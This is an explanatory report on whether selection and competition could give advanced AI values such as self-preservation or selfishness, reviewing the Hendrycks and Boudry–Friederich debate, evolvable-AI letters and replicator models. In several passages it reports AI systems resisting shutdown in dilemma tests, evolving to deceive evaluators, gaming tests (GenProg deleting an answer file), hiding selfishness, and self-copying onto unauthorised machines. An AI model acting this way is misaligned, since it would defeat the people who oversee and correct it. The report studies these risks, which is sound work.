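# Which values could arise in advanced AI from selection and incentives alone

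## What it means for a value to arise without training data

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes choices has preferences of some kind, and broadly, these could come from training data or from selection and incentives. Present systems learn most of what they know from human writing, and they pick up human likes and dislikes along with the facts. But some values may arise in an advanced system whatever text it was trained on, because systems that hold them earn more reward, stay in use longer, spread to more machines or reach their goals more often. This second account is modeled on biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that an animal spits out a bitter berry without being taught about poison, because natural selection weeded out the animals that kept swallowing such berries.

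This report mainly concerns AI systems at or above the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Other writers, including Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require AGI to match human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The difference between these definitions has little effect on what follows.

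Most leading AI systems today are built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents. Developers then refine it in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. "Training data" here means the text and other examples that a model learns to predict or imitate. Rewards score the model's outputs without giving it anything to copy, so they can strengthen a tendency that no document described.

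### Three reasons to keep a promise

A value is a stable preference that guides an agent's choices across many situations. Heylighen calls values "systematic preferences". Values need not be moral, so a steady preference for cheap electricity would count, even if the agent felt nothing about it.

Suppose a software agent negotiates contracts and has never broken one. Promise-keeping may be a terminal value for the agent, something it wants for its own sake. It would then honour a costly promise to a bankrupt firm that could neither reward nor punish it. Promise-keeping may instead be an instrumental value, which the agent holds only because a good reputation brings better deals. It would then accept a profitable breach that nobody could ever discover. Or promise-keeping may be a heuristic, a learned rule of thumb that an agent drops once it is no longer rewarded. An agent that acquired this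 heuristic because its training scored fulfilled contracts highly would also keep its promise to the bankrupt firm, out of habit and without calculating whether to, but further training in a market that rewards breaches would gradually remove the habit.

Nobody could tell these agents apart on an ordinary working day. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes the general point that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives. Evidence about values therefore has to come from unusual cases, such as the secret breach or the market with altered payoffs.

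An incentive can also turn an instrumental value into a terminal one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that loses good deals because potential partners cannot trust it. If the agent can rewrite its own goals, it has a reason to make keeping commitments a terminal value and to let others inspect the change. It would make the change for instrumental reasons, but afterwards it would value keeping commitments for its own sake.

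### Four routes around the data

The simplest way for a value to arise without training data is through reasoning about means. An agent with a goal some years away can work out that it must keep operating until then, even if its training data contains no such advice. Bostrom argues that certain means serve so many goals that almost any capable agent would pursue them, a thesis called instrumental convergence. By itself, this reasoning produces instrumental values, which last only as long as they serve the agent's underlying goal.

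The training signal can install a preference more directly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a robot with a circuit for grabbing trash. If grabbing trash brings high reward when trash is near, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit, which then has more influence over the robot's behaviour. Broader motivations gain influence in the same way. To predict how strongly training will favour a motivation, the essay recommends asking what the motivation would make the system do, and then how much those actions would cause training to preserve it.

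The reward signal seldom favours a single set of values. An agent that wants reward can score as well as one that has a distant goal and seeks reward in order to stay in service, and an agent that follows a patchwork of narrow rules may match them both. Training also can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries. According to the essay, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain cheats that would have raised their scores, because they never stumbled on them. What a model tries first depends heavily on its pre-training, so the pre-training data still influences which values arise.

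Selection can continue among deployed systems. Selection is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of their traits, and it requires variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. Companies retire some agents and duplicate others. The trait that spreads can also be outside the neural network. The same essay considers a memory store that every running copy of a system can read and write, where some notes persist and shape behaviour while others disappear. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can pass on its whole accumulated memory without loss, which no animal can do, and they suggest that AI systems may therefore come under "quite alien" evolutionary pressures.

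Reflection is the least understood route. A capable enough agent could examine its own goals and change them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses an argument by the philosophers Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent system could reason about ethics as well as about means, and that this would be enough to avert catastrophe. Häggström asks whether such a system would ever revise its goal after thinking about it. It might not, because an agent that judges a new goal by its present one will usually count the change as a loss. Bostrom lists exceptions, including when an agent wants to win others' trust and when a complicated goal takes up storage but hardly ever matters. Reflection also has to start from the agent's existing concepts and preferences, and much of that comes from data. It therefore produces values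 independently of the data only if agents with very different starting points would reach the same values.

### The counterfactual test

"Independent of training data" is a claim about what would happen if things were otherwise. A value is independent in this sense if it would still appear when the data were very different and the pressure stayed the same. Let *V*(*D*, *S*) be the probability that an agent with training data *D*, under pressure *S*, ends up with the value. *S* stands for whatever does the favouring: a reward rule, a market, or the plain usefulness of some means. The claim has two parts:

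- *V*(*D*, *S*) stays high as *D* changes a great deal and *S* does not.
- *V*(*D*, *S*) falls if *S* disappears or reverses.

Without the second condition, a quirk of the network's design that showed up under every pressure would pass for a product of selection.

A fair test of whether a value depends on training data compares agents whose data differs widely in content but leaves them about equally capable. Capability has to be held roughly equal because it also comes from data. A network trained on random characters could not plan, so its failure to value survival would not show whether that value depends on the data's content.

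A harder problem is that human preferences can enter through the selection pressure itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the ratings serve as the reward. A model might become polite under such training whatever it had read, so its politeness would pass the test for independence from training data even though it came from human preferences. A claim of independence should therefore specify the pressure, since "would arise under human ratings" is a much narrower claim than "would arise wherever agents compete for computing power".

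This is also why a chatbot's statement that it wants to survive is weak evidence that it does. A model with a real preference for survival might well say so, but so would a model that had merely learned to continue human documents, because many of those documents contain people who want to live or fictional machines that plead not to be switched off. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives a similar explanation for the human-like manner of AI assistants: predicting text accurately requires a model to produce realistic human dialogue and stories. Denials are no stronger evidence, since post-training can just as readily teach a model to deny wanting to survive.

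### Three comparisons that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment varies the training data while keeping the pressure the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The models then faced thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. The bad answer always had some practical appeal, such as self-preservation, more resources or escape from shutdown.

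| Text about AI in pre-training | Bad answers, questions matching the synthetic documents | Bad answers, questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added good examples.

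So a model's apparent preference for self-preservation can depend heavily on what it has read about AI. However, the experiment does not refute the idea that selection produces such a preference, because nothing in it selected for survival. The post-training consisted of example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, and choosing to avoid shutdown did not help any model last longer. The filtered model's 31% is not evidence of a preference that arose without data either, because that model still read what people write about wanting to live, and random guessing between two answers would have given 50%. A decisive experiment would use models trained on far more dissimilar data and select all of them for survival.

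Another type of experiment holds the model fixed and varies the pressure on it. If the same network develops opposite tendencies under opposite rules, its training data cannot explain the difference, because the data was the same in both cases. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, with a control group in which agents were copied and replaced at random.

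That control, copying with no selection, is needed because copying is rarely neutral. When a language model rewrites a parent agent's instructions to produce its offspring, it may tend towards longer or more careful wording each time. After twenty generations, this bias would have changed the whole population without selection. Only change beyond that baseline is evidence of selection.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed three lineages of models that copied themselves with mutations, and only the score on a task affected which copies continued. In a lineage with a block-catching task, the score rose from 0.475 to 0.96 within 72 steps. Features that did not affect the score, such as a stored story and stored facts, drifted. A lineage with a knowledge task did not adapt because no helpful mutation occurred. Selection cannot produce adaptation without suitable variation, and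 even a large change in a trait may be due to chance.

### Why possible does not mean probable

The best-known claim about the values of advanced AI is the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any "final goal", or terminal value. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent system might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach, and its intelligence would only make it better at counting them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical lesson that building a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

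The orthogonality thesis does not imply that all goals are equally likely or that no value could be favoured in advance, though people sometimes read it that way. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends it only as a claim about which agents can exist. Armstrong excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong expressly declines to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in practice, and expects real developers to aim at a narrow target among the possible goals. Some of the confusion comes from the wording. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong's fallback claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, reads most naturally as a statement about likelihood.

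*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is workable in some environment, from a strong version, on which almost any pairing is workable in every environment. Selection is a problem only for the strong version. A species that strove for its own extinction is possible, as *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) observes, but nobody should expect natural selection to produce one.

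How likely an AI is to end up with a value depends on how often the value first appears and how strongly selection then favours it. *The behavioral selection model* compares this, roughly, to Bayesian inference, in which one multiplies a prior by the weight of new evidence. Suppose pre-training leaves a harmless value nine times as likely as a power-seeking one. If selection favours power-seeking threefold, the odds are still 9 to 3 for the harmless value. If selection favours it twentyfold, the odds become 20 to 9 for power-seeking. The fittest value can therefore lose when it starts rare and selection is weak. The orthogonality thesis implies only that few of the starting probabilities are exactly zero, and doesn't specify their size or the strength of selection.

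Heylighen goes further and denies that the thesis applies to language models at all, because they choose words that are both plausible and acceptable to human readers and so take in knowledge and values together. An agent without values to determine what is relevant would have too many options to consider, since an answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10<sup>2000</sup> sequences. This is a fair argument that intelligence needs some values, but a much weaker one about which values it needs. Tice and colleagues cut the rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%, while average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. This suggests that developers can alter a model's leanings with little loss of competence. And if values come with the text, they depend on the training data, and different text should bring different values.

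*Nature < Nurture for AIs* makes a bolder argument for convergence. Networks that classify images well tend to form the same internal features, such as curve detectors, because those features work. The essay argues that values are built out of concepts, so what works should narrow the range of values too. It describes an alternate history in which octopuses invented modern AI, and predicts that by then they would hold reasonably human values, because a civilisation must learn to cooperate on a vast scale before it can make computer chips. This is the most extreme version of the counterfactual test, since it removes every human document but keeps the pressure to cooperate. The essay acknowledges that the argument is missing a step, because a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also coordinate very well.

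## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

Selection can shape the values of AI systems only if the systems differ from one another (variation), their offspring inherit these differences (heredity), and the inherited differences affect how well the systems survive and reproduce (differential fitness). According to *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin first stated these conditions for organisms in 1970 and restated them more abstractly in 1985.

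A population cannot adapt by natural selection if it lacks variation, heredity or unequal survival. Suppose a factory builds delivery robots from a fixed blueprint. Chance flaws make some robots last longer than others, but the next batch comes from the same blueprint and inherits none of these differences, so the robots never get sturdier.

People copy AI in several forms, and each form meets the conditions in its own way.

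| Form | Variation | Differential fitness | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers train many versions, with different data and methods | Companies build on some versions and retire others | New models reuse old designs, data and training environments, and sometimes the trained network itself |
| Prompts | Users and other models reword them | People reuse the ones that work | Text copies exactly, apart from edits |
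| Agents | Agents differ in their goals, tools, memories and permissions | Customers run more copies of the agents that finish their tasks | New copies receive the old memory, tools and code |
| Companies' products | Rival firms offer different designs | Buyers choose between them | Each release builds on the last one and borrows from competitors |

Heredity is the condition for natural selection that AI models least obviously meet, since a company may train each new model from scratch. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that heredity only requires successive versions to resemble each other, which they do whenever developers reuse an effective architecture or dataset. Web browsers have evolved this way for thirty years. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google's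 Chrome.

It matters which of these forms selection acts on. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes an objection by the writer Eric Drexler that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. Many biologists treat the gene as what selection preserves, because individual animals die too soon. A chatbot session is also short-lived. The trained network, the prompt or the training recipe lasts longer, and a tendency can spread if it helps one of these get copied, whatever its effect on the running copy. A model that shuts down without resistance after every task might well spread faster than one that tries to keep each session going.

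### The argument from competition

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the best-known evolutionary argument about AI on Lewontin's conditions. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition puts AI systems under natural selection, which may become a dominant force in their development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development lacks the special circumstances in which it produces altruism.
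3. So the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish.

To support the first premise, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents goals and limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous firm weakens the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agents have all the options of the law-abiding agents and a few more, so they generally do better, and they spread. After months without an error, managers stop checking the agents' work, because checking costs money. The process could also be very fast, since many generations of AI could pass in minutes, while human generations take decades. A small advantage could therefore transform the population before anyone noticed.

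The second premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, because the more violent lions would leave more offspring. Hendrycks expects something similar among AIs. If one AI is easy to deactivate and another is so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, people will deactivate the first and keep the second, even if neither AI wants anything.

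Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish in this sense. The definition is so broad that the second premise is almost automatically true, since whatever selection favours is bound to be good at spreading. Even a spell-checker that displaced its competitors would count as selfish. Boudry and Friederich make the same point with cocker spaniels, whose genes could be described as cunningly using floppy ears to manipulate breeders. The alarming conclusion also requires agents that put their own survival or power ahead of what people want from them.

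Hendrycks's historical evidence also doesn't establish that conclusion. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that displaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand, so competition favored performance over transparency. But developers and their customers wanted that performance, and this doesn't show that they will tolerate selfishness. Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread starts with being useful to its user and also includes merely appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking, but Hendrycks doesn't establish how much each trait would matter.

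### Breeders and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so they hold both for gazelles that flee from lions and for poodles bred by people. But Hendrycks's evidence for predicting selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that biologists can ignore the difference when they ask whether a population evolves, but argue that it matters for predicting what the population will become.

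One way to make the difference precise is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". In this framework, evolution is a matter of degree, and each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. Textbook cases, such as a wild animal population that accumulates small inherited changes, are near one corner of the space. Slime molds, growing empires and most computer viruses are further from that corner because they lack some of the usual features.

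One dimension is the fidelity of copying, and evolution works best when copying is accurate but not perfect. DNA replication makes about one mistake per 100,000 letters, and repair mechanisms reduce that rate at least a hundredfold. A computer can copy a file without mistakes, so AI systems that only duplicated themselves might hardly vary. Boudry and Friederich ask whether the variation would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and whether the changes would be small edits or complete redesigns, which Hendrycks leaves open.

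Traits can also pass horizontally, between members of the same generation. Animals inherit traits from their parents, but an AI company can adopt a competitor's idea within weeks. When every lineage takes up the same improvement, the lineage that invented it gains little, and Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction". This is true of selection between whole lineages, but horizontal transfer may help a single trait spread faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares borrowed code to the antibiotic resistance genes that bacteria pick up from very different bacteria, without having to wait for a lucky mutation. Horizontal transfer is therefore little reassurance if the trait is a skill at avoiding removal.

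Boudry and Friederich emphasize foresight most. Engineers partly understand what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more, because a breeder who picks the parents can produce tame animals even from random variation. By the usual biological criterion, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by that criterion, since developers built GPT-5 and it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

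Domestication can reverse what blind selection favours. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them, but other breeders have produced dogs that fight. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could control their reproduction completely and breed them for lethality. The values that emerge depend on what the breeders want and how well they can tell whether they are getting it.

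### Can a market be a breeder?

No single breeder is in charge of the AI industry, and competition can lead to results that none of the competitors wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to two other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators punish them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

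These cases show that markets can select for safety when buyers, courts and regulators insist on it. They are a weaker guide to AI, because everyone notices an air crash, while someone whose AI adviser flatters them may never find out and may even prefer it to an honest one. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has many more uses, each with its own ways to fail. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though they grant that breeding could always go wrong and that varieties of potato often turned poisonous. The potato example weakens their reply, since nobody had selected for poison. Similarly, in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a penalty for longer answers produced agents that were usually wrong, though nobody had rewarded errors.

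An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich find this circular as an evolutionary explanation, because such an AI must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. For deception to evolve gradually, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without any designer noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it covers only selfishness that selection creates. If a selfish tendency came from somewhere else, such as human writing or the AI's reasoning about how to achieve its goals, designers who could see only behaviour might preserve it by mistake. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out that danger and say only that it would not be Darwinian.

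Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", as escaped farm animals do. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They believe these conditions do not hold at present.

Boudry and Friederich add that a superintelligent system might escape human control without undergoing blind evolution, because it could plan its own development. But it would plan by its own criteria, which need not include human welfare. Planning also speeds up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare ordinary Darwinian evolution with two alternatives, one in which systems pass on improvements they have learned and another in which they also generate and choose their own variants. When learning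 is effective enough, each added ability makes adaptation faster, which leaves people less time to notice a harmful change.

### Danger without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that selfishness is the thing to fear. Their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Like Hendrycks, they warn about AI evolution, but for a different reason. If they are right, evolving AI systems could be dangerous even if breeders can keep them unselfish. The wrong answers in the simulated market are a small example of selection causing harm without any agent pursuing its own interests.

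In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen instead criticized Hendrycks for drawing such extreme conclusions without first building a formal model, though evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models. He wanted a model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can offer AIs contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff. The second idea assumes that an AI wants something people can give or withhold, and whether it does is a question about its values.

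Several models have appeared since. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, assumes that AIs design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. This builds in Cowen's first point, since people control fitness throughout. Even so, if fooling human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. People who copy the systems that please them would then get systems that are good at pleasing them, whether through ability or deception. Harris suggests that it would be safer to base reproduction on performance on a well-defined task than on human judgment.

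*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which AI systems depend on human cooperation to reproduce. A lineage that behaves in only one way can do badly everywhere at once when conditions no longer suit that behaviour. Behaviour that benefits humans can hedge against this shared risk, so selection may favour a lineage that mixes it with self-directed behaviour over one that sticks to either. These models show that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on further facts, especially how accurately people can judge what they are copying and how much AI systems still need people. They do not establish which way real AI systems will evolve.

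### What evolved in software without being asked for

For more than thirty years, researchers have watched programs evolve in experiments where the programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space and computing time. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes these experiments as instances of evolution rather than simulations of it, because they meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

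The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, on a laptop. He gave the programs no task. Those that copied themselves faster left more copies, and that was the only measure of success. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that replicated faster evolved first. Then came parasites, which had lost the ability to reproduce without the help of other programs. Hyper-parasites and immune defences followed. Programs also began to recombine their code, a primitive form of sex, and some came to reproduce cooperatively.

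Tierra is the clearest evidence that selection among programs can produce exploitation that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about values, because a parasite in Tierra is a short string of instructions with no preferences that guide it across different situations. The same selection process also produced cooperation.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives experimenters more control. Each organism is a program that must copy its own instructions one at a time, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, but researchers can also reward it with extra computing time for tasks such as adding two numbers. The extra time lets it copy itself faster. Real AI systems may well be subject to a similar mix of self-copying and human choices about what to reward.

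People can choose a reward and still not get the result they wanted. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes two notorious examples from GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one, researchers asked GenProg to fix a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. It evolved a program that returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score.

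GenProg's researchers controlled every act of reproduction, yet their programs learned to cheat without anyone intending it. The researchers selected programs for passing a test, and a program could pass without sorting. This also qualifies Harris's advice about objective criteria. A mechanical test removes the incentive to charm a human judge, but it still rewards any program that finds a gap in the test.

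### The 2026 exchange over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment determines which systems spread. This distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral AI.

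The three authors are much less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders can stay in control. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow outwit a farmer, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control cows. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A system could be dangerous without great intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts without having any. If it copied itself efficiently enough, it would eventually take resources that people need.

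They also doubt that AI has breeders in the relevant sense. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection at length. They point out that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained network is free to download. Even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for engagement, offensive capability or the ability to get past filters. The critics think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

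Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed that essay. He argues in the essay that users with different tastes still act as breeders, much as medieval farmers bred their crops without coordinating. The variety in their tastes, he argues, makes AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type. When criminals breed AI for fraud, the harm comes from human intentions. Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire for control, since chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to manage.

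The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Boudry and Friederich note, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they expect developers to build systems that do. The point about many breeders is better, but it doesn't cover the case where breeders with different tastes select by the same criterion. If thousands of users each keep the agent that brings in the most money, convergence becomes more likely.

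In July 2026 PNAS published the letter with a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is grave and irreversible. They add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto machines without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

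Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also cause harm: opposition to nuclear power has led to many early deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified crops to many cases of blindness and stunted growth. Deception presupposes a feedback loop in which the deceiver's own future is at stake, and Boudry holds that a deployed model's propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong, because if users prefer a flattering model and its developer builds the next version on it, deception does affect what gets copied, as Harris's model describes. Boudry's claim that a model does not need any interest of its own to write deceptive text is better supported, since human writing is full of deception.

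The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. Boudry expects the result to be a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. The self-copying experiments weaken Boudry's claim that the danger is remote, because they show that a former technical obstacle is gone. They are not yet evidence of evolution in the wild, which would require copies to persist, vary and compete over many generations.

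### Placing a real system between breeder and ecosystem

Most real systems lie somewhere between the two scenarios. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until it is measurable. They propose assessing five properties: whether a system can create new instances, what those instances inherit, how changes arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach. They would also require developers to keep records of descent and to be able to revoke any variant.

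| Question | Closer to the breeder scenario | Closer to the ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies? | A person approves each one | The system starts them itself |
| What do new copies inherit? | Only what the developers chose to release | Memories, prompts, tools or code that earlier copies wrote |
| Where do changes come from? | Planned revisions by engineers | Agents that rewrite, merge or retrain themselves |
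| What decides which copies last? | Tests that people set and can change | Success at getting money, attention or computing power, or at evading removal |
| What can the system reach? | A sealed test environment | Browsers, cloud accounts and other people's machines |
| Can people find and stop every descendant? | Yes, with records of descent and a shutdown procedure that works | No, some copies would survive a recall |

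The first and last questions matter most, because control of reproduction separates breeding from blind selection. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. It picks a coding agent from an archive and uses a language model to write a modified version, so changes arise much as they would in an ecosystem. But Boudry is right to count it as breeding, because human-made coding tests largely decide which agents have offspring, and none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

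An open-weight model is harder to classify. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can alter them, but each one runs only as long as someone finds it worth running. An agent that paid for its own servers from its own earnings would be much closer to the ecosystem end, even if a person had launched it and its code never changed. If it could also revise its code and pass the revisions on to new copies, it would meet all of Lewontin's conditions without a human breeder choosing which copies survive.

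## How to calculate whether a value will spread

Lewontin's conditions settle whether a population of AI systems can evolve, but predicting which values will spread takes some arithmetic. The simplest tool is the replicator equation. A variant's share of the population rises if its holders multiply faster than average and falls if they multiply more slowly:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub>(*f*<sub>i</sub> − *F*)

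Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of agents that hold variant *i*, *f*<sub>i</sub> is their fitness, or growth rate, and *F* is the population's average fitness. Shares change only because fitness differs between variants, so if a boom in demand raised every variant's growth rate by the same amount, their shares would change no faster than before.

Suppose half of a large population of coding agents value tidiness and rewrite messy code without being asked. The extra work reduces their growth by 1%, so a tidy agent leaves 99 copies for every 100 an untidy agent leaves. The ratio of tidy to untidy agents starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per generation. Tidy agents make up 1% of the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 99, which takes about ln(99)/0.01, or 460, generations. That is 38 years if a generation lasts a month, or 19 days if it lasts an hour. Falling from 1% to 0.01% would take about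 another 460 generations, so a value that slightly reduces growth can persist at low levels for a long time.

The same arithmetic can describe how a single network changes during training. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, raise the probability of actions that earn more reward than expected. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that under some of these methods the probabilities follow a replicator equation, with expected reward in place of growth. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation, with random noise added, for a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) finds that in groups of learning agents, policies with above-average reward become more common while the others gradually disappear.

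### Copying errors can outweigh selection

The replicator equation in this form assumes that every copy inherits its parent's value exactly. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, drops that assumption. It divides the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to copying:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

An agent has the trait to degree *z* and leaves *w* copies, whose trait values differ from its own by Δ*z* on average. *Z* and *W* are the population averages of *z* and *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average change in the trait during copying, weighted by the number of copies each agent leaves.

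For tidiness, each tidy agent scores 1 and each untidy agent scores 0, so *Z* is the tidy share. The selection term is about −0.0025, so selection alone reduces the share from 50% to 49.75% in one generation. If a language model writes the instructions for each new agent and makes 1% of the untidy agents' copies tidy, the copying term adds half a percentage point, twice what selection removes. At that error rate, tidiness would eventually spread to every agent. If the model made only 0.1% of those copies tidy, the tidy share would settle at 10%, which is the error rate divided by the proportion by which tidiness reduces an agent's copies.

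The Price equation is true of any population, because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Frank (2025) describes it in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* as a notation for change that assumes nothing about its causes. It is therefore useful for analysing an experiment afterwards but not sufficient for a forecast. To look more than one generation ahead, a forecaster also needs a theory of what the environment rewards, in order to predict how the covariance will change.

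### Small populations and popular values

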